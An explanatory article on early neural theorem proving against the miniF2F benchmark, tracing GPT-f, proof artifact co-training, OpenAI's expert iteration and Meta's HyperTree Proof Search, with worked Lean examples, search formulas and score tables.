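# Early neural theorem proving on miniF2F, from GPT-f to HyperTree Proof Search (2021–2022)

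## How GPT-f searched for proofs, and its first scores on miniF2F

Neural theorem proving means training neural networks to write mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step. miniF2F is a set of 488 problems for testing these networks, taken from mathematics competitions and from school and university courses. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) introduced the set and reported the first scores on it, which came from GPT-f, a prover that OpenAI had built on the design of its language model GPT-3. The best score was 29.2%, on the test half of the problems in the proof language Lean. By May 2022 OpenAI had raised it to 36.6% and Meta to 41.0%.

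AI has since far surpassed this level. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the contest that supplies miniF2F's hardest problems, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported the first perfect score by an AI in July 2026. The early results are still useful as the start of a trend line, but interpreting them correctly requires knowing what the programs did and what each percentage counts.

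### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics formally that checks each step. The first miniF2F scores come from two proof assistants, Lean and Metamath. In Lean, the user states a theorem and then types commands called tactics. Each tactic acts on a goal, a statement still to be proved, and either proves it or replaces it with new goals. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

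*Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example adapted from Lean's library. The theorem is that if two integers *a* and *b* differ, then *a* − *b* is not zero.

| Tactic | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|
| (start) | for all integers *a*, *b*: if *a* ≠ *b*, then *a* − *b* ≠ 0 |
| `intros a b h hab` | a contradiction, given *h*: *a* ≠ *b* and *hab*: *a* − *b* = 0 |
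| `apply h` | *a* = *b*, given the same two facts |
| `apply int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab` | nothing |

Lean treats "*x* ≠ *y*" as shorthand for "*x* = *y* leads to a contradiction". The first tactic can therefore add *a* − *b* = 0 to the assumptions, and the second can change the goal from finding a contradiction to proving *a* = *b*. The last tactic cites a library lemma that numbers whose difference is zero are equal.

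Tactics are small programs that build a proof term, a single expression containing the whole argument. A small trusted core of Lean checks this term, so a tactic can do a lot of work on its own without risking correctness. Some tactics settle routine algebra or whole systems of inequalities in one line. Lean also has mathlib, a library written by its users, which held more than 46,000 lemmas in 2021.

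Metamath has none of this automation. Its only rule is substitution. Each proof step takes a theorem already in the library and replaces its variables with expressions so that its conclusion matches the current goal. The theorem's hypotheses, with the same replacements, become the new goals. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, work through the first step of a proof that 3 + 2 = 5. The step uses the transitivity of equality, which gives *A* = *C* from *A* = *B* and *B* = *C*. Matching the conclusion to the goal sets *A* to 3 + 2 and *C* to 5 but doesn't determine *B*, so whoever writes the proof has to come up with 4 + 1. This leaves two goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the definition of 5 proves the second.

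Proofs at this level of detail are long. Metamath's website counts 26,323 steps in a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 that goes back to the axioms. Proofs can avoid most of these steps by citing earlier theorems, but they are still long by Lean's standards. Polu and Sutskever wrote a program to generate arithmetic proofs in Metamath. Its proofs averaged 19 steps for adding numbers of up to three digits and 292 for division with numbers of up to eighteen digits. Other systems generally do either with one tactic. For ordinary mathematical text, Polu and Sutskever estimated that the formal version is 10 to 20 times as long as the informal one in Metamath, and 1 to 3 times as long in Lean.

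### GPT-f, step by step

Polu and Sutskever chose Metamath anyway, because its simplicity suits a language model. A goal and the list of theorems proved so far completely describe the state of a proof, and checking a step is fast. They split the roughly 38,000 proofs in the main Metamath library into about 3 million steps, and wrote each as a line of text containing the goal followed by the step the human author took. GPT-f is a transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-3, trained to continue such lines. Given a new goal, it writes a step, including any expression that, like 4 + 1 above, does not follow mechanically from the goal. Polu and Sutskever used a generative model because it could invent such expressions.

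A single guess is seldom enough, so GPT-f searches. It keeps a tree of everything tried so far and a queue of open goals, which at the start holds only the theorem itself. It then repeats one operation, the expansion:

1. Take the goal at the head of the queue.
2. Sample *e* tactics for it from the model (*e* = 32 in the main experiments) and drop duplicates.
3. Let the Metamath checker try each one, and discard those that fail.
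4. Add the new goals from the successful tactics to the tree and the queue.

The order of the queue decides where the effort goes. When the model samples a tactic, it also assigns that tactic a probability. GPT-f ranks an open goal *g* by adding up the logarithms of these probabilities along the path from the theorem to *g*:

score(*g*) = log *p*(*t*₁ | *g*₀) + log *p*(*t*₂ | *g*₁) + … + log *p*(*t*ₙ | *g*ₙ₋₁)

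Here *g*₀ is the theorem, and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the tactics that lead from it to *g*. The sum is the logarithm of the product of the tactics' probabilities, so the goal with the highest score is the one whose path the model assigns the highest probability. Two tactics with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 give a product of 0.10 and a score of −2.30. A single tactic with probability 0.08 scores −2.53, so GPT-f would expand the goal two steps down before the goal one step down. This is called best-first search. But each further tactic can only lower the score, so in practice the search tends to explore many short paths before it follows any of them far.

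The search stops when it finds a proof or has made *d* expansions, normally 128. Each proof step takes at least one expansion, so a search with *d* = 128 cannot find a proof of more than 128 steps. Because sampling is random, a second search from scratch may succeed where the first failed, and Polu and Sutskever gave each theorem several attempts. The resulting score is usually called pass@*k*, the share of problems proved in at least one of *k* separate searches.

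GPT-f proved 56.22% of about 1,000 theorems held out from training. The best earlier system for Metamath, MetaGen-IL, had proved 21.16%. Scores on a separate validation set show several sources of this improvement. A model with 700 million parameters, trained only on Metamath proofs, proved 31.58%. The same model proved 42.56% when it was first pre-trained on general web text and then on a mix of program code, mathematics papers, and questions and answers from a mathematics forum. Pre-training on web text alone gave 39.61%, so the mathematical mix accounted for about three of the 11 points gained from pre-training. Two rounds of retraining on the prover's own searches, which also taught it to estimate whether a goal was provable, raised the score to 47.21%.

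For the final result, Polu and Sutskever doubled the search budget to 256 expansions and raised the number of attempts from 4 to 32. This sixteenfold increase in search effort per theorem added the last nine points, bringing the validation score to 56.50%. A larger network did not produce a similar gain. With 1.5 billion parameters and the same pre-training, the model proved 42.39%, no better than the model half its size.

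### Moving the method to Lean

Lean offered stronger tactics but less training data. Han and colleagues collected every human-written tactic in mathlib and Lean's core library, which gave them about 128,000 examples. A large model trained on these soon began to memorize them. To address this, they developed proof artifact co-training (PACT), which extracts more training data from the proof terms that Lean stores for each proof.

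For example, in the proof term for the theorem about *a* − *b*, the fact *h* takes a proof that *a* = *b* as its argument. Removing that argument lets Lean report what is missing: an expression that proves *a* = *b*, given *h* and *hab*. This is the goal a user saw after typing `apply h`, and the removed argument is a correct answer. Any part of any proof term can be removed this way, so a proof of a few lines yields dozens of examples. Han and colleagues turned them into nine tasks, which include predicting the next lemma the proof uses, filling in the missing piece, identifying which available facts that piece needs, and predicting the theorem's name. Together the nine tasks supply over 21 million examples.

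The model trained on these tasks and on the human tactics at the same time. It proved 48.4% of 3,071 held-out mathlib theorems, against 32.2% for a model trained only on the human tactics. To check whether the extra tasks merely kept the model from memorizing, Han and colleagues applied a standard technique against memorization to the tactics-only model. This raised its score to just 33.6%, so the full model must have learned something from the extra tasks. Leaving out 755 test theorems that might have been in the full model's web training text lowered its score by one point. It proved only 37.1% of 2,807 theorems added to mathlib after the data collection, many of them about new definitions.

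### What miniF2F contains

GPT-f had now proved 56% of its test theorems in Metamath and 48% in Lean, but these figures don't show which prover was better, because each is a share of a different library's theorems. Many of those theorems are technical lemmas that exist only because of how the library defines things. Zheng and colleagues built miniF2F to give all systems the same problems. They wrote the statements by hand, at roughly 15 minutes each. In 2021 the full set existed in Lean and Metamath, and versions for two other proof assistants, Isabelle and HOL Light, were under way.

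The name miniF2F refers to the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal from researchers around Lean to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the IMO. The challenge is "formal to formal", meaning that the AI receives each problem as a formal statement and returns a formal proof. Daniel Selsam, one of its founders, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that IMO problems are the hardest kind that clever people can learn to solve with some reliability. In 2021 the IMO was too hard to be a useful benchmark. In an exchange on the Lean community's chat forum (Morrison, Rute and Selsam, 2021), Scott Morrison wrote that even one point out of 42 would be extremely impressive. Jason Rute, one of the developers of PACT, expected miniF2F to be more informative because its problems range from easy to very hard.

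The set has two halves of 244 problems, a validation half for use during development and a test half for reporting results. Zheng and colleagues split the problems at random within each type and difficulty level, so the halves have the same make-up. Each contains:

- 20 problems from the IMO
- 60 from two American contests for school students, 45 from the AMC and 15 from the harder AIME
- 130 from MATH, an existing collection of problems in ordinary English with difficulty levels from 1 to 5
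- 34 further exercises in algebra, number theory and induction

IMO problems make up 8% of the set, and more than half of it comes from the MATH dataset, so "Olympiad-level" in the paper's title describes only the hardest problems.

miniF2F has few geometry or combinatorics problems because a problem had to be expressible in most proof assistants, and in 2021 few of their libraries covered more than the basics of either subject. The set consists largely of algebra, number theory and inequalities, and Zheng and colleagues warned that this could skew research towards those areas. Some formal statements are easier than the original problems, and some contained mistakes. A later version for Lean 4, listed as Reservoir's *MiniF2F*, corrects many of these mistakes.

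### The 2021 scores

For the first scores, Zheng and colleagues ran a 700-million-parameter GPT-f model on each version of the benchmark. The Lean model was trained with PACT. Every search was limited to 128 expansions, with 16 tactics per expansion. They also ran a search without a neural network, based on the Lean tactic tidy, which tries a fixed list of tactics (17 in this case) on every goal. This search is deterministic, so one attempt is enough.

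| Prover | Proof assistant | pass@1, test | pass@8, test | Average proof length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f with PACT | Lean | 24.6% | 29.2% | 2.5 |
| tidy search | Lean | 18.0% (44 of 244) | – | 1.8 |
| GPT-f | Metamath | 1.3% | 1.6% | 20.3 |

GPT-f scored about 30% only in Lean. In Metamath, with the same method and search budget, it proved about four of the 244 problems.

Much of the Lean score also comes from Lean's own automation. The tidy search solved 23 problems in its first expansion, which means that a single tactic from its list, with no further information, was a complete proof. It had solved 44 after eight expansions and no more after 128. The language model proved everything the tidy search did and added between six and seven percentage points with one attempt, and about eleven with eight. Even this gain may overstate the model's contribution, since tidy was a weak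 baseline. Polu (2021) shared the results in *MiniF2F*, a thread on the Lean forum. Morrison, who had started writing tidy before mathlib existed, called it "embarrassingly bad" there and explained that it had been tuned for basic category theory. Zheng and colleagues had added four stronger tactics to tidy's list, but Polu said that they had not studied it closely and only wanted a decent point of comparison.

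One problem shows what the model added. Its label in the benchmark is `algebra_sqineq_2unitcircatblt1`, and it asks for a proof that if *a* and *b* are real numbers with *a*² + *b*² = 2, then *ab* ≤ 1. GPT-f's proof in Lean is one line:

`nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]`

The tactic `nlinarith` extends `linarith`, which proves inequalities by contradiction. According to mathlib's *linarith* page, it assumes the opposite of the goal, here *ab* > 1, and tries to show that this assumption and the hypotheses cannot all be true. It can add these statements together and multiply them by constants, treating *a*², *b*² and *ab* as unrelated unknowns. It finds no contradiction from *a*² + *b*² = 2 and *ab* > 1 alone. The square brackets contain extra facts for it to use, and `sq_nonneg (a - b)` is the fact that (*a* − *b*)² ≥ 0, which expands to *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab* ≥ 0. Substituting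 2 for *a*² + *b*² gives *ab* ≤ 1, which contradicts the assumption.

The other two facts in the brackets are unnecessary. According to mathlib's *Linarith preprocessing* page, `nlinarith` automatically adds *t*² ≥ 0 for every *t* whose square appears in the problem, which covers *a* and *b*. The square of *a* − *b* does not appear in the problem, so the proof has to supply that fact. The tidy search fails here because it can call `nlinarith` but cannot give it any facts. In the forum thread, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether the AI had found the line without human help. Polu answered that it had, with no human input beyond its training on mathlib. He added that the model's web text might include informal solutions to benchmark problems, but he doubted that this mattered, since the model had done no worse on 2021 contest problems that were newer than the text.

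GPT-f did not prove this inequality in Metamath. Metamath has no `nlinarith` to do the algebra, so the model would have to write every rearrangement itself as a substitution, and it could get any of them wrong. If, for illustration, it found a usable step 95% of the time, it would complete a hundred-step proof only 0.6% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also note that even simple exercises can take hundreds of steps in Metamath, and a search limited to 128 expansions cannot reach a proof of that length, however good the model's guesses are.

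They hypothesize that access to high-level tactics explains the gap between the two systems, and this is probably right. The two models were also trained on different data, and Rute had cautioned in the thread that comparing proof assistants always partly involves comparing their libraries. But the tidy search, which has no training, still proved about eleven times as many problems with Lean's tactics as GPT-f did in Metamath.

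Even in Lean, GPT-f proved far fewer of the harder problems. Among the number theory problems from MATH in the test half, it proved 10 of 11 at the easiest level and 2 of 16 at the hardest. Zheng and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, GPT-f could not prove problems that needed more than two steps of real mathematical reasoning.

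## Training on the prover's own proofs: OpenAI's expert iteration

GPT-f learned mostly from proofs people had written, and Lean's library contains very few contest problems. A prover can also produce its own training data by searching for proofs of many statements, keeping the ones Lean accepts, and training on them. Polu and Sutskever had already done two rounds of this in Metamath. The method is called expert iteration, a name that comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which applied it to the board game Hex. A slow tree search, the "expert", finds good moves. A neural network learns to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search.

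When a statement is far too hard for a prover, the search fails and gives the prover nothing to train on, and the prover has no general way to turn the statement into easier ones. A program that learns a game by playing against itself avoids this problem because its opponent is always as strong as it is. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, set out to solve the problem for Lean. They argued that the main function of self-play is to supply a curriculum, a series of problems of rising difficulty, and that a large set of statements of varied difficulty could replace self-play. The prover would prove the easy ones first, train on those proofs, and then be able to prove slightly harder ones. Writing the statements takes much less work because they don't need proofs.

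### The training loop

The procedure has two preparatory steps and three that repeat:

1. **Train a base model.** A network with 774 million parameters, the same size as in 2021, trains on web text, then on code and mathematics, and then on the human tactics in mathlib and part of the PACT data. It can propose tactics but has no value function, meaning an estimate of how promising a goal is.
2. **Bootstrap it.** The base model runs one search on each of about 25,000 mathlib theorems, ordering goals by probability as GPT-f did. Training the base model further on the successful searches produces the bootstrapped model, which has a value function.
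3. **Search.** The current model searches for a proof of every statement in the training set, with up to 512 expansions per search and 8 tactics per expansion.
4. **Collect the successes.** The steps of each proof become examples of good tactics, and the goals in each successful search become examples for the value function. These join the examples from earlier rounds, without duplicates.
5. **Retrain.** The base model trains for one pass on the whole collection plus the human tactics from mathlib. The result is the model for the next round.

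Polu and colleagues repeated steps 3 to 5 eight times. They went back to the base model each time, so progress carried over from one round to the next only through the growing collection of proofs. They found that removing duplicates was important for keeping the process stable.

Failed searches contribute nothing to the training data. Successful ones also contain goals that the search opened but never proved, which the value function needs as negative examples. Some are mislabeled, since a goal may be provable even though the search ended before proving it.

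All the searches of a round finish before retraining starts. Meta's rival method, online training, updates the model while the searches are still running.

### Estimating how much of the proof is left

GPT-f's earlier value function estimated whether a goal was provable at all. Polu and colleagues replaced this with an estimate of proof size, the number of tactics still needed. They sorted goals into 11 buckets:

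- bucket 0 for goals that the search did not prove
- bucket 1 for proofs of more than 20 tactics
- buckets 2 to 10 for shorter proofs, in even steps, with bucket 10 for the shortest

The same network that proposes tactics also predicts the bucket, by writing a single symbol after the goal. The search looks at the probability *p_b*(*g*) that the network assigns to each bucket *b* for goal *g*, and takes a weighted average:

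*v*(*g*) = (1/10) × Σ *b* · *p_b*(*g*)

The paper's formula divides by the number of buckets, 11. But the paper also gives *v*(*g*) = 1 for a goal that is certain to be in bucket 10, so the divisor has to be 10. The choice of divisor does not affect the order in which the search expands goals. If the network gives a goal a 50% chance of being in bucket 10, a 30% chance of bucket 6 and a 20% chance of bucket 0, then *v* = (5 + 1.8 + 0)/10 = 0.68.

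The search expands the goal with the highest value. Unlike GPT-f's original score, this value depends on what remains to be proved, so a goal far down the tree can be expanded first if its proof looks nearly finished. The search also favors short proofs, which become the training data for the next round.

Estimating proof size worked only slightly better than estimating provability, with a pass@1 of 56.3% against 55.6% on the held-out library theorems in mathlib-valid. The whole bootstrapping step had a much larger effect, raising pass@1 from 46.7% to 56.3%, but this gain combines the effects of the value function and of training on the model's own proofs. On miniF2F-valid, bootstrapping raised pass@1 only from 28.4% to 28.5%. Polu and colleagues concluded that a value function trained on library theorems transfers poorly to contest problems.

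*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) uses a closely related value function, which also averages over buckets, but its buckets represent the depth of the remaining proof tree. Its small prover, whose code and training data are public, scores 50.8% on miniF2F-test at pass@16.

### Three training sets

The simplest experiment used only the roughly 25,000 mathlib theorems, with one search per theorem in each round. Pass@1 on mathlib-valid rose from 56.3% to 62.6%, and each doubling of the number of rounds added about two percentage points.

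It is not obvious that this should work, since the model had already trained on a human proof of each of these theorems. Polu and colleagues suggest that the loop helped by finding new proofs of the same theorems and proving a few harder ones each time. The number of training theorems proved rose from 17,390 to 19,476, while the average proof shrank from 4.8 tactics to 4.0. Some of the model's proofs differ in substance from the human ones. For a lemma stating that a product of inverses equals the inverse of the product, the human proof handles the case where a factor is zero separately, whereas the model's proof uses induction on the set of factors. By the last round, more than 90% of the training data came from the model.

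To test whether more searching alone would work as well as retraining, Polu and colleagues ran the same loop without retraining, using the bootstrapped model for every search. They also estimated how this version would have done if the computing power used for training had gone into more searches. Even then, the cumulative pass rate, the share of theorems proved at least once over all rounds so far, grew clearly faster with retraining.

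This experiment could not show whether the loop works its way up from easy problems to hard ones, because the theorems all had human proofs and nobody had graded them by difficulty. For that, Polu and colleagues wrote a program that generates inequalities. It starts from well-known ones, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and fills in random expressions. It then combines the results, for example by adding or multiplying two inequalities. The number of combinations, from 0 to 6, is the depth. One example at depth 0 is

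2*a*(*a* − 68) ≤ (*a* − 68)² + *a*²

which says that the square of the difference between *a* and *a* − 68 is not negative. At depth 4, a statement can fill several lines with nested fractions, powers and logarithms.

OpenAI added 5,600 generated inequalities, 800 at each depth, to the mathlib theorems. Only a separate set of 100 inequalities, all at depth 1, came with proofs. After eight rounds, expert iteration had proved only 6 of the 800 statements at depth 6, and searching without retraining had proved none. Since the supplied proofs stopped at depth 1, the model could only have reached depth 6 by building on its own proofs. Contest problems have less in common with one another than these inequalities do, so progress on them should be harder.

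The third training set was aimed at miniF2F. It combined the mathlib theorems and the inequalities with miniF2F-curriculum, a set of 327 problem statements that Polu and colleagues formalized by hand. They took 302 from two textbooks for students preparing for contests such as the AMC and AIME, and 25 from the training part of the MATH collection, mostly at its hardest level. They checked that none of the 327 was in miniF2F. In each round, the model ran eight searches on each of these statements and one on each of the others.

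By the end, the model had proved 100 of the 327 problems. (One of the 100 contains a typing error, which Bailey (2022) pointed out in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, a thread on the Lean forum.) Polu and colleagues took the low number as a sign that the set had too few problems at each level of difficulty. The extra training made the model slightly worse on library theorems, where its pass@1 was 61.7% instead of 62.6%, but improved its miniF2F scores.

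### Where the gain on miniF2F came from

The table shows all the scores, with the 2021 results of Zheng and colleagues for comparison.

| Model | Test, pass@1 | Test, pass@8 | Test, pass@64 | Valid, pass@1 | Valid, pass@8 | Valid, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f with PACT (2021) | 24.6% | 29.2% | – | 23.9% | 29.3% | – |
| Bootstrapped model | 25.9% | 31.1% | 33.6% | 28.5% | 35.5% | 41.2% |
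| After eight rounds on mathlib | 27.2% | 33.0% | 35.2% | 31.3% | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| After eight rounds on the full set | 29.6% | 34.5% | 36.6% | 33.6% | 41.2% | 47.3% |

The best test score rose by 7.4 points, from 29.2% to 36.6%, but less than half of this came from the eight rounds of expert iteration. At pass@8, the bootstrapped model was already 1.9 points ahead of the 2021 model. Iterating on mathlib added 1.9 points, and the inequalities and miniF2F-curriculum added 1.5, or about four problems out of 244. The last 2.1 points came from making 64 attempts per problem instead of 8.

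More attempts could also substitute for further training. With 64 attempts per problem, the bootstrapped model proved 33.6% of the test problems, slightly more than the mathlib-iterated model proved with 8.

With the 2021 search settings, the new base model scored 31.8% at pass@8 on the validation set, compared with 29.3% for the old model. Polu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better pre-training and a newer version of mathlib. Their new settings, which sample up to twice as many tactics per search, raised the score to 33.6%, and bootstrapping raised it to 35.5%.

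The model's pass@8 score rose by 11.9 points on the validation half but only 5.3 on the test half, even though the 2021 model had done equally well on both. Much of this gap existed before the eight rounds began, so the new training problems can't be the main cause. Polu and colleagues offer no explanation. Part of the gap may be chance, since a score on 244 problems has a standard error of about three points, and part may come from design choices made while watching the validation scores. The test scores are therefore the safer measure of progress. OpenAI's announcement, *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), gave the improvement as 29.3% to 41.2%, which is the pass@8 result on the validation half.

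The full run took about 2,000 A100-days, equivalent to running 2,000 of Nvidia's A100 data-center chips for a day. The average search took about 0.1 A100-hours. At that rate, the roughly 266,000 training searches over eight rounds account for about 1,100 of the A100-days, and making 64 attempts at each test problem takes another 65. OpenAI also kept the network small to limit computing. Larger networks had a higher pass@1, but making more attempts with a smaller network often gave a better final score for the same amount of computing.

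### An olympiad problem in one line

The two halves of miniF2F contain 40 IMO problems, and the models proved two of them. One, from 1961, is much easier in its formal version than in the original. The other is `imo_1964_p2`, which asks for a proof that if *a*, *b* and *c* are the sides of a triangle, then

*a*²(*b* + *c* − *a*) + *b*²(*c* + *a* − *b*) + *c*²(*a* + *b* − *c*) ≤ 3*abc*

Only the model trained on the full set proved it. Its proof is a single call to `nlinarith`, the tactic that GPT-f had used in 2021 to prove *ab* ≤ 1. The model supplied the tactic with the facts that (*b* − *a*)², (*c* − *b*)², (*a* − *c*)² and (*c* − *a*)² are nonnegative. These differences between the sides appear nowhere in the problem. Polu and colleagues note that the proof needs these facts, though either of the last two can be dropped because (*a* − *c*)² and (*c* − *a*)² are equal.

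The facts work because the right side of the inequality minus the left side equals

½ [(*b* + *c* − *a*)(*b* − *c*)² + (*c* + *a* − *b*)(*c* − *a*)² + (*a* + *b* − *c*)(*a* − *b*)²]

In a triangle, any two sides together are longer than the third, so the factors in front of the squares are positive and the whole expression cannot be negative. The tactic can multiply known facts, so it can look for a combination like this by itself. The model supplied the main idea of the proof by choosing the right squares, but it did not have to plan a sequence of steps.

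Other proofs required the model to come up with a mathematical object. In one AMC problem from 2020, students must identify what kind of number ((*n* + 2)! − (*n* + 1)!)/*n*! always is. The answer is a perfect square, so the Lean version requires a number whose square equals the expression. The model generated *n* + 1, and Lean's algebra tactics verified the equality.

Polu and colleagues thought their models' main weakness was that they could seldom chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning. The models sometimes stated an intermediate result and proved it first, but these results were usually shallow and did little to change the structure of the proof. Polu and colleagues described the models as "still very far from being competitive with the brightest students" in these contests.

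### The same loop in later provers

Polu and colleagues expected that their method could scale up if computers, rather than people, translated problems from ordinary mathematical language into formal statements. Later provers did this. For *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained on 1.78 million statements, most of them machine-translated. Their model writes whole proofs without a search, but the training loop is nearly the same. In each of eight rounds, they collected the proofs that Lean accepted and retrained from the same base model. The resulting model scored 57.6% on miniF2F at pass@32.

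Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL*, kept the tactic-by-tactic search but ran about 10 million searches per round, about 300 times as many as OpenAI had in 2022. After a number of rounds their prover stopped improving. They thought it had settled into a narrow set of proof strategies, so they had the current model prove all the old problems again, kept only the most useful steps, and trained a fresh model on them. The new model did worse at first and then overtook the old one. The system scored 95.08% on miniF2F-test with the help of a second language model that breaks each theorem into intermediate results, a kind of planning the 2022 prover could rarely do.

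Returns still diminish with each round. *OptProver* (2026), which applies the loop to optimization problems, reports its largest gain in the first round. Newer systems also use failures, which the 2022 loop discarded. *OProver* (2026) trains its model to repair failed proofs using Lean's error messages, and scores 93.3% on miniF2F at pass@32.

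## HyperTree Proof Search: Meta's search and training method

In May 2022 Meta raised the best score on miniF2F-test to 41.0% with a prover called Evariste. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) replaced both main parts of OpenAI's method, using HyperTree Proof Search (HTPS) instead of best-first search and online training instead of the separate rounds of expert iteration.

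### Why a proof is a hypertree

A Lean proof that *n* ≤ *m* implies *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k*, for natural numbers, can start with the tactic `induction k`. This replaces the goal with two others, the case *k* = 0 and the step from *k* to *k* + 1, and both must be proved. The case *k* = 0 is just the assumption. The step takes two more tactics, one to cancel the extra 1 on both sides and one to cite the induction hypothesis.

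An edge in an ordinary tree joins two nodes, but a tactic joins a goal to a set of goals, which may have several members or none. A tree with edges of this kind is called a hypertree. A finished proof is a hypertree with the theorem at its root and an empty set at the end of every branch.

This structure is a poor fit for the form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) used in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero's search follows a single line of play to a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position with a neural network, and updates its estimates for the moves along the line. A proof can be treated as a game, with one player choosing tactics and an opponent choosing the hardest of the resulting goals. An earlier Metamath prover, Holophrasm, worked this way. However, such a search can neglect a goal that looks easy but cannot be proved, and a proof fails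 if even one of its goals is impossible. Dead ends are also more common than in chess, because tactics often produce unprovable goals, while a weak chess move seldom loses the game at once.

Lample and colleagues noticed that most tactics create only one or two goals, so it is practical for a search to follow all of them. Each pass of HTPS therefore selects a partial proof, with one tactic for each goal, from the theorem down to goals the search has not yet expanded. Proving all of these unexpanded goals would complete the proof. Best-first search, by contrast, takes goals from its queue without regard to which proof they belong to, so it may jump between unrelated attempts.

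### One pass of the search

The paper illustrates a pass with a theorem *g* for which the search has already found three tactics. The selection step picks the tactic that leads to goals *g*₀ and *g*₁, then picks a tactic for each of these goals. The tactic for *g*₀ leads to *g*₂ and *g*₃, and the tactic for *g*₁ leads to *g*₄. Selection stops at *g*₂, *g*₃ and *g*₄ because none of them has been expanded.

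In the expansion step, the policy model proposes tactics for *g*₂, *g*₃ and *g*₄, and Lean runs them. One tactic proves *g*₂ outright. The others leave new goals, which the search adds to the hypertree. If Lean rejects every tactic for a goal, the search marks that goal invalid and stops using any tactic that leads to it.

Back-propagation then carries values up to the theorem. A solved goal has the value 1 and an invalid one 0. For the rest, a value function, here called the critic, estimates the probability that the prover can solve the goal. The value of a parent is the product of its subgoals' values:

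*v*(*g*) = *v*(*g*₀) × *v*(*g*₁)

The paper gives 0.1 as the critic's estimate for *g*₃ but no estimate for *g*₄. The calculation below assumes 0.5 for *g*₄.

| Goal | Source of the value | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *g*₂ | solved | 1 |
| *g*₃ | critic | 0.1 |
| *g*₄ | critic (assumed) | 0.5 |
| *g*₀ | *g*₂ × *g*₃ | 0.1 |
| *g*₁ | *g*₄ | 0.5 |
| *g* | *g*₀ × *g*₁ | 0.05 |

The search records 0.05 as one more result for the tactic it chose at *g*, and does the same lower down for the tactics at *g*₀ and *g*₁. These records guide the next selection. For Lean and Metamath, HTPS selects tactics by a rule from AlphaZero called PUCT, which takes the tactic *t* with the highest value of

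*Q*(*g*, *t*) + *c* · *P*(*t* | *g*) · √*N*(*g*) / (1 + *C*(*g*, *t*))

where

- *Q*(*g*, *t*) is the average value that earlier passes returned for *t*, or 0.5 if none has tried it
- *P*(*t* | *g*) is the probability that the policy model gives to *t*
- *N*(*g*) is the number of completed passes through *g*
- *C*(*g*, *t*) is the number of passes that chose *t* at *g*, including any still in progress
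- *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores

Suppose that *c* = 1 and nine passes have gone through *g*. Eight used the tactic leading to *g*₀ and *g*₁, which has probability 0.6, and returned 0.05 on average. One used a tactic with probability 0.2 and returned 0.1. The rule gives 0.05 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.25 for the first tactic and 0.1 + 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.40 for the second, so the next pass uses the second tactic again, even though it has the lower probability. The counts include passes still in progress, which spreads simultaneous passes over different partial proofs.

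Multiplying the subgoals' values assumes that the subgoals are independent, an assumption Lample and colleagues made for simplicity. Subgoals of one tactic often involve similar mathematics, so a prover that can solve one can probably solve the others. If two subgoals each have a 0.5 probability of being proved and always succeed or fail together, the chance of proving both is 0.5, but the product is 0.25. The rule may therefore underrate tactics that split a goal into several parts.

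*Nazrin* (2026), on a later Lean prover, credits HTPS with pioneering this use of products. Other successors abandoned it. *Aristotle* (the Harmonic Team, 2025) keeps the hypertree but works first on the hardest goal a tactic creates. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also rates a set of goals by its hardest unsolved member. Both return to the two-player picture that Meta rejected, though they still require a proof of every goal.

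### Training while searching

Meta ran proof search and training at the same time. In the Lean experiments, 200 provers searched for proofs while 32 trainers updated the model on the results, each on its own A100 chip. A controller assigned the provers statements to prove. The provers loaded the newest version of the model every five minutes, so a proof found by one could soon improve the others' searches.

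The model has 600 million parameters and serves as both policy and critic. Before online training, it trained on the source text of mathematics papers, then on mathlib, the PACT data and a set of computer-generated theorems. Online training still included the human-written proofs.

A successful search often contains several proofs of the same theorem, and Evariste learns from only one. In Lean, it learns from the proof whose tactics take the least computing time. Lample and colleagues worried that the model would otherwise rely on slow automatic tactics and never learn the underlying arguments. After three days of training with this choice, the model had proved 50.4% of the miniF2F-valid problems, compared with 47.5% when it learned from the proofs with the least depth. The choice also made the simple tactic `rewrite` about three times as common and reduced the share of the automatic tactic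 `simp` by more than a third, though `linarith` was as common as before.

The critic is also trained on failed searches. Its target is 1 for solved goals and 0 for invalid ones. For a goal that the search visited often but neither solved nor found invalid, the target is the average value of the goal's best tactic. OpenAI counted such goals as failures when training its value function.

### Scores and training costs

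Each score below is a pass@64 rate unless marked otherwise, and Evariste's searches could run to 5,000 expansions, about ten times OpenAI's limit.

| Model | Statements used for search during training | miniF2F-test | miniF2F-valid | Training cost (A100-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | none | 35.3% | 38.5% | 50 |
| OpenAI's model | mathlib, inequalities, miniF2F-curriculum | 36.6% | 47.3% | 2,000 |
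| Evariste, one day | mathlib, miniF2F-curriculum | 38.9% | 46.7% | 230 |
| Evariste, seven days | mathlib, miniF2F-curriculum | 40.6% | 47.5% | 1,620 |
| Evariste, final | miniF2F-valid | 41.0% | 58.6% (cumulative) | 1,360 |

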